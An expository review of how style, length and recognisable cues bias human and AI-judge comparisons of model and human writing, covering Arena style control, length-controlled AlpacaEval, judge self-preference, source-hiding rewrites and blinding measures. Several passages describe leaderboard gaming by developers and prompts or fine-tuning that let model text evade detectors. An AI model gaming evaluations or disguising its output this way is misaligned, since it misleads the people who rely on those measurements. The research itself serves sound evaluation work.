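LMSYS normalized the style features so that their coefficients could be compared. Assuming the usual unit of one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win an otherwise even comparison 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only about 51% of the time.

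The rankings moved more than you might expect from these small percentages, because many models had similar scores. Models whose scores were too close to separate could share a rank.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
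| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two "mini" models fell furthest when LMSYS controlled for style, which fits the suspicion that small models had been winning votes with presentation. Length had by far the largest coefficient, yet Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone. A model's rank depends on how unusual its style is as well as on how much voters respond to that style.

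Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard on which an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before style control and fourth after it. Scale AI also controlled for loading time because users tended to prefer the slower answer, and it suspects they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Loading time is a clue unrelated to the text, and the problem would be far worse in a study that showed human answers being typed live.

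### The leaderboard since 2024

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, according to its description of its public dataset. It does not do this for its web development, image and video leaderboards. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, written when the site was called LMArena, expanded the list of style features to include the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

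LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the coefficients were fairly stable between April and July 2025. However, they don't carry over to every task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

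In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases it had found in votes collected by interrupting a conversation with one model. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the same company's model had written the earlier replies.

Some users try to break the blind by asking a model for its name. Arena uses an AI model to find these conversations and removes them, which in July 2025 excluded less than 4% of votes. It cannot remove the votes of people who recognise a model's style without saying so, and strong AI models can often identify which lab's model wrote a text.

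### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval replaces the human voters with an AI judge. Each model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

The win rate was easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

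To correct for this, they asked what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. They fitted this equation to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = *s* + *c* × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + *d* × difficulty of the instruction

The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so the tenth extra paragraph adds much less to the length term than the first. The last term allows for instructions that the baseline handles unusually well or badly, and *d* is how much more or less that difficulty affects the new model than the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average chance of winning across all instructions, calculated from the other two terms with the length term set to zero. A model compared with itself still gets 50%.

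After the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% with the same prompts. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote about a third less than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The ranking of the models also came closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement had a *p*-value of 0.07, so it could still be due to chance.

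Agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena is weaker support for length control than it looks. The votes predate Chatbot Arena's style control, so they include people's own preference for long answers, and Dubois and colleagues call them only a "silver standard". Removing all influence of length from the AI judge's verdicts would not necessarily bring them closer to these votes. The result suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than people did.

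The corrected score could still be manipulated somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a small Llama model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

### When longer answers contain more

Style control can remove real quality. Suppose the voters in the invented example don't care about length. A's answers are longer because they more often include useful extra information, and voters choose whichever answer helps them more. The table of votes could be the same, and the calculation would still cut A's share from 66% to 55%, although in this case 66% would be the correct figure.

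The length coefficient combines voters' taste for length with the value of anything that tends to come with length. If the 0.8 in the example is 0.2 of taste and 0.6 of useful content, the correction should remove only the 0.2, and A would then win about 63% of the time. Nothing in the votes shows how to split the 0.8, because the equation has no term for content.

The 2024 coefficients show one feature standing in for another in this way. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the statistical model left out length, but fell to 0.031 when LMSYS added it. This suggests that much of the apparent liking for lists came from whatever made the answers with lists longer. The length coefficient might also shrink if someone could add a measure of content. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may be both longer and better. Conversely,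 if weak AI models pad their answers, length goes with poor content, and the coefficient understates how much voters like length itself.

Dubois and colleagues noticed that a developer could exploit the length correction by having a model cut its answers short on every question it expected to lose. The calculation would then attribute those losses to length, and the correction would credit the model for longer answers it never wrote. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the calculation attributes a poor record to the model's strength before its answer length. This guards against deliberate manipulation, but it does not separate a taste for length from a preference for content in ordinary answers.

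Arena's newer terms raise the same question. Arena treats it as a bias to remove when a model does better because the earlier replies came from the same company's models. In the 2025 data, Gemini models did better when Gemini models had written the earlier part of the conversation, and LMArena's explanation was that they perform better with such a context. If so, the voters were correctly rewarding better answers. Removing the effect still makes sense for a ranking, since a model shouldn't gain from the luck of which model wrote the earlier replies.

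Randomly varying the length of answers would isolate its effect better than adding another term to the statistical model. Voters could see the same content at two lengths, so any difference in their choices would come from the wording. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such trials require someone to rewrite the answers, which creates other difficulties.

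### When every model answer is longer

The invented example could be solved only because B sometimes wrote more than A. Suppose A is now a model and B a human, and the model's answer is longer every time. The table then has only its first row, which gives the single equation *s* + *c* = 1.0. If voters ignore length, *c* is 0, and the model would win 73% of the time at equal length. If *c* is 1.0, the two are equally good. If *c* is 1.5, the human is better, and the model would win only 38% of the time at equal length. All three values of *c* fit the votes perfectly, so we could not tell which is right by collecting more votes of the same kind.

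The length gap between real answers also varies, so a researcher could try to extrapolate the trend to answers of equal length. Suppose the human always writes 50 words, and the model wins 65% of the time when it writes 100 words and 75% when it writes 200. If the gap is measured as LMSYS measured it, as the difference in length divided by the total length, the trend implies that the model would win 50% of the time at equal length. If the gap is measured as the plain difference in words, the trend implies 59%. Both measures are reasonable, and the votes can't be used to choose between them because nobody voted on a pair of equal length.

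This is rarely a serious problem on a leaderboard of models, because dozens of models with different habits are compared on thousands of prompts, and each writes the longer response in some pairs and the shorter one in others. When humans are compared with models, the difference in length can run mostly in one direction, as it did in Hannover. A researcher could keep only the pairs in which the human wrote as much as the model, but those pairs may involve unusual questions or unusually diligent people. The method works best in studies like the one of therapy replies, where both sides wrote about the same amount and there was little to correct.

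Researchers can't safely apply a length coefficient from a leaderboard of models to comparisons between humans and models. Arena found that the effects of style differ between search and chat, even though the same kinds of models wrote all the answers. A patient may take length as a sign of care in a doctor's reply but see it as padding in a chatbot's.

Even with perfect overlap, style control would not restore blinding, because it adjusts the votes for measured features after raters have read the original texts with all their clues. If raters recognise the model by its choice of examples and mark it down for being AI, that penalty applies to its answers at every length, so the calculation includes it in the strength gap *s*. A bias against AI can therefore appear as a difference in ability in a style-controlled comparison of people and models.

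### Whether style should count

Length and layout are mixed cues, and people disagree about whether a ranking should remove them at all.

One argument for leaving style effects in the rankings is that formatting can help the reader. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and an answer that buries the oven temperature in a paragraph is worse. When LMSYS announced style control, it remarked that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". On Scale AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists, ranked ninth. Controlling for formatting alone moved it up to fifth. The adjusted ranking may be a fairer estimate of what o3 knows, but the people who used it in the app still had to read the plain text.

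However, there is also evidence that presentation can hide serious faults. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave people and AI judges deliberately flawed answers, and answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked whether winning over AI judges corresponds to progress on more concrete measures, and their title, *Style Outweighs Substance*, gives their view of what such judges reward. A reader who wants a recipe in numbered steps presumably also wants the right oven temperature, and would change their vote if they learned it was wrong.

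Counting style also gives developers a reason to optimize for it. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard that differed from its public release. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public version and changed its rules. Dubois and colleagues found a milder sign of the same incentive. The models that lost most from length control were open-source ones trained on human preferences, for which AlpacaEval was an obvious target.

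Much of the disagreement over controlling for style goes away once the claim is specific. Style belongs in the result if the claim is that people would rather use one assistant than another, because users get the style along with everything else. But bold headings should not help a model if the claim is that it knows more about drug interactions than a pharmacist. Arena publishes rankings with and without style control, so readers can pick the one that fits their question, though neither shows how much of a longer answer's advantage was deserved.

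*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no right length, so a test should state a limit and make keeping to it part of the task. This would avoid part of the dispute. Researchers can also set limits for human writers, as in the therapy study. Setting limits in advance is better than any later correction, but it can favour whichever side writes more concisely, and it can't help with votes already collected.

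### AI judges and their own text

AlpacaEval uses the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, as both judge and baseline, so its results may be affected by *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. If GPT-4 Turbo overrates its own answers, every rival's win rate is too low. The ranking of the rivals might still be correct, but the win rates would not reliably show whether a rival is better or worse than the baseline.

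A model acting as judge may often pick its own answers because they are the best and it recognises this, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of bias. Researchers have found several ways to hold quality equal.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests medical answers at four lengths, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

self-preference = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

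If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the model's self-preference score is 1. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. The paper concludes that the judges are not impartial. But a judge can have a positive score without recognising its own work. For example, a model that favours medical advice beginning with the warning signs will write answers that way and also rank such answers highly.

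*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses another confusion, between self-preference and poor judgement. A judge that got a hard question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't identify the correct one, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer for the same reason. The paper therefore compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answers with how often it favours similarly inferior answers from a model of about the same ability. If a judge prefers its own wrong answers to correct ones 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answers 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

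Some preference seems to remain after such adjustments. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews work that adjusted for the quality of the answers and still found that judges favour models from their own family. Pombal and colleagues found the same when judges scored answers against a rubric, so using a rubric does not remove the problem. Other research in the review links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. On that account, a judge may favour text that it finds predictable, without guessing the source. This would fit the finding by Desai and colleagues that the best detectors were no better at spotting texts from their own family than texts from other families.

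Researchers who rank models can reduce AI judges' bias toward related models by using judges from several companies. That is not enough when comparing human and AI writing, because every AI judge is related to the AI side to some degree. One line of work in *Who Judges Matters* finds that judges favour models that function similarly to them, even outside their own family. If all models preferred model prose, judges from inside and outside a model's family would agree, and the measure in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* would show no bias.

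Detecting a shared taste of that kind requires human raters. In the literary experiment by Haverals and Martin, AI judges chose GPT-4's unlabelled passages less often than people did. The AI judges may still have had a taste for model prose, offset by the bias against AI work that they showed when the passages were labelled.

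## Rewriting texts to hide their source

Researchers can change the texts so that raters see fewer clues to the source, instead of correcting for style after the ratings. The methods range from setting a word limit to training a model on human writing. Stronger methods remove more clues but also change more of the work being compared.

| Remedy | Cues it removes | Cues it leaves | Possible effect on quality |
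|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Most of the difference in length | Wording, layout, ideas | Cuts useful detail from the wordier side |
| Shared template | Layout, missing sections | Wording, depth, often length | Makes writers add things they would have left out |
| Prompting the model to write plainly or like a person | Headings, lists, some favourite words | Much of the grammar, most ideas | Can change what the model says |
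| One rewriter for both sides | Most differences in wording and tone | Ideas, precision, difficulty | Can lift clumsy prose, flatten vivid prose and alter meaning |
| Training the model on human writing | Many habits of wording at once | Ideas, where the model still chooses them | Can make the model a better writer |

### Length limits and templates

A length limit is easy to apply but does little by itself to hide a text's source. Aharoni and colleagues capped GPT-4's moral answers at 600 characters, and judges still picked them out 71% of the time. A limit also removes more from the wordier side. Suppose a model needs 200 words to make four useful points and a person needs 80 words to make two. A 100-word limit hides the difference in length by removing about half of the model's points. That is fair if real readers only have time for 100 words, but otherwise it understates the quality of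 the model's answers.

Giving writers a shared template controls for more differences between texts than matching their length does. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers who study language technology to write one research idea each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, so a preference for certain topics could not reveal the source. The researchers and the AI system received the same instructions, the same worked example and the same seven-part template, which included an experiment plan and a fallback plan.

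The template made the proposals look alike and made it harder to leave gaps. It also changed their quality, because a researcher who would never have written a fallback plan had to write one. This helps a study of ideas, but it makes the proposals less typical of what people write without a template.

The human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI proposals 1,186, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. If the lengths followed normal distributions, someone who attributed every proposal of more than about 1,040 words to the AI and the rest to humans would be right 72% of the time. The researchers do not say whether they counted the words before or after rewriting the proposals. But the rewriting had to keep all the content, so much of the gap probably remained.

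### Asking the model to sound human

Asking for plain prose can remove headings and lists, as Freeburg found, but some models keep their other habits. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tried to make models write like particular people. Nine open-weight models, most of them small, wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each reply was supposed to match the style of a user who had answered the same post. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the models' replies from human ones.

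When the prompt only described the user, the classifier identified the source of replies correctly at least 85% of the time. The description did little to disguise the replies and sometimes made them slightly easier to detect. Adding ten examples of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. The researchers also had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that looked most human to a second classifier. After all these steps, accuracy was still 70–80%.

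The better prompts also changed which cues revealed the source. Hashtags and emojis had given away many of the replies on X, but with these prompts, average word length became the strongest cue on all three sites. Researchers who check only the cues their prompt was meant to remove will therefore overestimate how well it hides the source.

Replies that were harder to detect were also less like what the real user had said. The median score on a computed measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Pagan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sounding human and keeping the meaning.

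Their data suggest that the two aims are more unrelated than opposed. From each set of 20 replies, they also picked the one closest in meaning to the real reply. It was the same as the most human-looking reply 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If the aims conflicted directly, the two choices should have matched less often than chance. A sensible reply can also score low on closeness in meaning just because the real user made a different point. In a blinded comparison, a prompt about style can change what the model says, so its disguised answers may be better or worse than its usual ones.

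### Passing both sides through one rewriter

Style normalization rewrites human and model texts in the same style. Si and colleagues gave every proposal to a language model and told it to edit only the wording and formatting, replace informal phrases, and preserve the exact meaning. One of the researchers checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, expert judges who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time.

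Another group of researchers then reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

Some clues probably survived the rewriting, because the instructions forbade renaming any method and the names may have followed a pattern. The researchers' follow-up study lists eight randomly chosen ideas. All five AI titles start with a three-word name and a colon, such as "Adaptive Semantic Masking:" and "Conceptual Pivot Prompting:", and none of the three human titles does. Eight titles are too few to establish a pattern, but a reviewer who read several proposals might have noticed one.

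The rewriter also made one deliberate change to the content, replacing the names of older Claude and Llama models with those of the latest versions, which could make an outdated plan look current. The rule applied to both sides but helped whichever side had named older models more often.

Rewriting a text several times hides its source better than rewriting it once. In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) took the ideas in 846 computer science papers from before ChatGPT and had models generate their own solutions to the same problems. For each problem, one model summarised both the human and the AI idea. Models then paraphrased the summaries four times, making them simpler, shorter or more technical. The best classifier for telling human ideas from AI ideas scored 92 out of 100 on the summaries and 63 on the final paraphrases, where guessing would score about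 50. Paraphrases for non-experts hid the source best.

Part of this decline may have occurred because rewriting damaged the ideas. A technical plan retold for a layperson loses details that an expert reviewer would want to judge. Shahriar and colleagues checked about 1% of the versions by hand, which is too few to rule this out. The classifiers were also fairly weak by current standards. The best models tested by Desai and colleagues usually recognised human ideas even when a model had written all the prose.

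### Game-theory problems in one voice

In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested a more drastic rewriter. They collected about 150 game theory problems from undergraduate courses at five American universities. Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. GPT-5 wrote more than 100 problems from a short prompt, like one a busy professor might use, and more than 100 from a 277-line prompt that told it to avoid detection. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote solutions to all the problems.

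Gemini then rewrote every problem. It first reduced each one to a terse summary of its game theory, then used the summary to write a new word problem that the original solution still had to solve. The researchers selected 90 problems by professors and 90 from each GPT-5 prompt.

The evaluators were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game theory course. Each judged whether 40 problems came from professors or GPT-5, earning 50 cents for every correct guess. Of the 67 evaluators, 44 also saw the solutions. On average, the evaluators were right 50.9% of the time. Individual scores ranged from 30% to 70%, about the range pure guessing would produce. They mistook 55% of GPT-5's problems for human work and 43% of the professors' problems for GPT-5's.

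This is about as good as blinding can get with human raters. Even if every rater guessed the source of every text, a 50.9% rate of correct guesses would bias the comparison by only 0.018 times *b*, the number of points a text gains by seeming human. But nobody judged the problems in their original wording, so the students might have guessed no better without the rewriter.

### A difference that the students missed

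Golub and colleagues also tested whether all 2,680 judgments together contained a signal too weak to show in one person's score. They shuffled the labels "human" and "LLM" among the problems 10,000 times. Only 1.4% of the shuffles matched the evaluators' answers as well as the true labels did (*p* = 0.014). The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis that the professors' problems and GPT-5's came from the same distribution. Among evaluators who saw the solutions, the *p*-value was 0.002, and 53.4% of their medium- or high-confidence judgments were correct.

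These *p*-values probably overstate the evidence. If half the shuffled labels were "human", they would match the answers 50% of the time on average, however the evaluators answered. The reported average is 48.8%. Since evaluators answered "human" 56% of the time, that average fits shuffles in which only 40% of the labels were "human", although about half of the judgments were of human problems. The true labels would have beaten such shuffles by about 1.2 percentage points even if nobody could tell the problems apart. When the researchers tested the three groups of evaluators separately, no result was significant (*p*-values of 0.105, 0.488 and 0.404). Confident judgments by people who saw solutions came closer to significance, with *p*-values of 0.072 and 0.086 in the two groups.

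A classifier provides firmer evidence that the problems still differed. It used nine countable features, such as the numbers of words, equations and sub-questions. On problems held out from training, it distinguished the professors' work from GPT-5's with 67% accuracy for the short prompt and 70% for the long one. Chance would almost never produce such results with 180 problems in each comparison.

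The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the length of the problem.

| Average | Professors | GPT-5, short prompt | GPT-5, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the problem | 149 | 165 | 188 |
| Words in the solution | 293 | 312 | 299 |
| Solution words per problem word | 2.27 | 1.96 | 1.66 |

Gemini wrote every solution, so the difference cannot come from how the professors explain things. Golub and colleagues conclude that human-written problems require more reasoning relative to the length of their set-up. The solutions were about equally long, so the professors' problems seem to require about as much reasoning as the AI-written ones, but with a shorter set-up.

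The rewriter could not remove this difference because it had to keep the original solution valid. Suppose a professor's problem states one simple rule and has students work out a long chain of consequences, while GPT-5's problem spells out every payoff and then requires a similar amount of work. A rewriter can turn the rival firms in both problems into rival bakeries, but it has to keep the single rule in one and all the payoffs in the other. Faithful rewrites of other kinds of work would also preserve such differences. For example, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that AI reviews of papers concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty, compared with expert reviews.

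Such differences may matter to students or to the people whose papers are under review, so hiding them would change what the study compares. The game-theory experiment doesn't show which problems were better, because the evaluators judged only their source.

The long prompt asked GPT-5 for 100 to 150 words per problem in the manner of a "severe, curt professor", but the final problems were longer than those from the short prompt. Either GPT-5 ignored the limit or the rewriter added words. The long prompt brought the number of equations closer to the professors' average but moved the ratio of solution to problem further away. Hiding one cue strengthened another, as in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues.

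### When researchers carried out the ideas

A rewriter can hide the source without helping raters see which work is better. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on an idea, without knowing its source, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, also blind to the source, rated the papers and code.

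| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on all of these measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but when each idea is counted once, that lead could be due to chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see the results and also noticed problems such as missing comparisons with existing methods.

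The follow-up also removed the original prose by having human researchers write up every project, whether the idea came from a person or an AI. This is a very thorough form of normalization. Some of the AI ideas' early lead may therefore have come from how the proposals presented them. The fall in novelty scores is some evidence for this, because an idea's novelty does not depend on whether it works. But different reviewers scored the papers, and disappointing results may have led them to give lower scores on everything. Few studies could repeat this method, which took 100 hours per idea.

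### Training a model on an author's books

Researchers can train a model to write differently instead of disguising its finished texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task, with the same 20 sample excerpts and descriptions of each author's style. For 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, except the passages that the writers had to imitate.

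The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers then compared unlabelled pairs, each with one human and one AI passage. The writers never judged their own work. The table converts the paper's odds ratios into the share of choices that favoured the AI.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | AI trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
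| Other readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| Other readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Training also made the text much harder to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of those from the trained models. The typical cost was $81 per author.

Quality and detectability changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the experts' new preference came from better writing and how much from no longer recognising AI. The researchers measured detection with software and did not ask readers to guess the source. But recognition alone probably can't explain a rise of 31 percentage points, because in the label experiments described earlier, telling people the source lowered their choice of AI text by only about 7 to 16 points.

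The two effects are hard to separate. A cliché, for example, can suggest that a model wrote a passage, but it also makes the passage worse, so removing it both helps hide the source and improves the prose. Among expert readers, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high detector score and a low preference for the prompted passages. After training, that figure was 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

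Training changes the model, so the results apply only to the trained version, not to the one people normally use. The human writers also had less material to work from, since their instructions contained 20 excerpts while the model was trained on every book. In the social media experiment, Pagan and colleagues found that training made some models' replies easier to detect.

### Whether rewriting changes the thing compared

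The main objection to rewriting is that it improves weak prose and flattens strong prose, so raters no longer judge what the people and the model wrote. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives some evidence for this. Three models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction. Students who revised their own essays made smaller and more varied changes.

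In one case, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It also dropped the word "perhaps". A rater would mark the student down for an argument that the model had broken.

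These models' prompts included an expert's suggestions for improving each essay, which may partly explain why the rewrites went too far. The rewriters in the studies of research ideas and game-theory problems had stricter instructions, but a model told to preserve meaning may still change it.

Using the same rewriter for both sides does not ensure equal treatment. Suppose a rewriter moves the writing quality of each text halfway towards 7 out of 10. Human texts that average 5 rise to 6, and model texts that average 6.5 rise to 6.75, so the model's lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.75. A rewriter that is itself a language model may leave prose like its own almost untouched. If the model's texts stay at 6.5, the model's lead shrinks to 0.5 points. Against the same model texts, skilled human writers who average 8 would drop to 7.5, and their lead would shrink from 1.5 points to 1.

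A gap in quality is a clue to the source, so a rewriter that hid the source perfectly would also erase the difference the researchers wanted to measure. A good rewriter should remove only the cues that are irrelevant to the research question.

Which cues a rewrite can safely remove depends on the claim being tested. The wording of a game-theory problem matters less than the problem itself, so a careful rewrite loses little. In a poem or a letter of condolence, most of the quality is in the wording. The therapy replies that Lamm and colleagues studied fall in between, since a rewriter could keep all the advice and still remove the warmth that patients need. Rewriting is therefore reasonable when testing who has better ideas or gives more accurate advice, but not when testing who writes better.

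### How to check a rewriter

Researchers can measure some of this damage by having one group rate the original texts and another rate the rewritten ones. But if the gap between human and model scores changes, the rewriter may have either removed a bias by hiding the source or changed the quality of the texts.

Two more groups could help separate these explanations. Researchers would tell both groups the true source of every text, then show one group the originals and the other the rewrites. Both groups would have the same beliefs about the source, so any difference in their scores would have to come from the rewriting. If the human texts scored 0.3 points higher after rewriting and the model's texts scored the same, the rewriting would have favored the human texts.

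Someone who is not a rater should also check that each rewrite means the same as its original. For the game-theory problems, the checker can test whether the old solution still works. For medical advice, the checker can list every recommendation, dose, warning and expression of doubt in the original and record which ones the rewriter kept, changed or dropped. Doubt belongs on the list because losing a "perhaps" can change the advice. The check has to cover both human and AI texts. Si and colleagues describe one only for the human proposals, but a rewriter could also improve a vague AI proposal by filling in a missing detail.

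New readers should then guess the source, some from the originals and others from the rewrites. Neither Golub and colleagues nor Si and colleagues report guesses about the originals, so their results near 50% do not show how much the rewriting helped. If the rate of correct guesses falls from 75% to 55%, the rewriting has helped hide the source, and some loss of quality may be worth accepting. If it falls only from 52% to 51%, the researchers have risked changing the texts for almost no gain and would do better to use the originals.

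## Measuring guesses and designing around a failed blind

Rewriting can leave clues to the source, so researchers still need to find out whether raters guessed it, but many never ask. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomised trials of psychedelic drugs, whose effects are hard to mistake for a placebo's. Fewer than a third of those trials had checked whether the blinding worked. Asking takes little effort, but the answers depend on when the question is asked and how it is worded.

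### When to ask

Asking raters about the source after every text makes them look for clues, as probably happened in the therapy study. Asking only at the end protects the scores, but by then raters know more than they did while scoring. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, people took a placebo or one of two small doses of LSD in separate sessions. They identified the treatment correctly 54% of the time at the end of each session and 64% of the time at the end of the study, when they could compare the sessions (chance was 33%). After rating 40 texts, someone may likewise realise that all the ones with numbered lists came from the same source, but this realisation can't have affected the early scores.

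Researchers can also ask raters to guess the source before they judge the work. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists received diagnostic material prepared by either an AI system or a junior colleague. They had to say whether it was AI-generated before making their own diagnosis. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest. Asking first prevents raters from basing their guess on a finished judgement, but it makes every rater think about AI before judging.

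Splitting the panel avoids some of this trouble. Most raters would score the texts and hear nothing about sources until the end, while a smaller group, chosen at random, would also guess the source after each text. If the two groups' scores differ by more than chance, asking for guesses has changed the ratings. The main group's final questionnaire should begin by asking who they think wrote the texts, before it mentions AI. Aharoni and colleagues asked in this order, and very few participants suggested a computer before the researchers mentioned one. Answers to the open question help researchers estimate how many raters formed a guess about AI (*g* in the earlier formula), and answers to the later questions help them estimate how often guesses are right (*p*).

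### What to ask

Researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue against it because its meaning changes with the person asking. In their trial of a heart procedure, 8 of 28 patients (29%) at one hospital said they didn't know whether they had received the real procedure or a sham, compared with 52 of 72 (72%) at another. They attribute the difference to how staff and patients talked to each other, and propose that patients who have no idea pick a group at random.

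Forcing a guess, though, hides the difference between a rater who suspected AI all along and one who never thought about it. Researchers can keep both pieces of information by accepting "don't know" and then asking for a best guess. In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, Boulind, Avery and colleagues (2011) did this with 26 surgical patients, each given one of two kinds of pain relief. One group seemed better at guessing its treatment when "don't know" was allowed, but the other seemed better once the forced guesses were added. Each group had only 13 patients, so a few answers were enough to reverse the order.

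People who answer "don't know" sometimes really don't know. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reproduces figures from a 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug in which researchers pressed the undecided patients for a guess. Among these patients, 48% of those on the drug and 44% of those on placebo guessed that they were taking the drug, so their guesses contained almost no information.

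Raters should also say how sure they are. In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, a rater assessed patients without being told whether they had taken psilocybin or the vitamin niacin. A year after treatment, the rater guessed correctly for 27 of 34 patients, more than luck would explain, with an average confidence of about 7.9 out of 10. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study showed that confident guesses can be wrong, but a confident wrong guess can change a score as much as a confident correct one.

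Loth and colleagues' 100-point slider, on which higher means more likely human, records both the rater's guess and their confidence. A researcher can put these answers directly into the bias formula. If model texts average 40 on the slider and human texts 55, the difference of 0.15 replaces *m* − *h*, the gap between the shares of model and human texts that raters take for AI. This assumes that being half sure a text is AI moves its score half as far as being certain does.

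Finally, raters should explain their guesses in their own words before they see any list of possible reasons, because a list encourages stereotypes about machines. Researchers should read these explanations carefully. When Petroff and colleagues asked heart patients whether each guess rested on definite information or was just an assumption, some patients counted far-fetched interpretations as definite information.

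### Bang's blinding index

The usual summary of such answers is Bang's blinding index, which researchers calculate separately for each group:

Bang's index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

Both shares are fractions of the whole group, including those who said "don't know". The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly.

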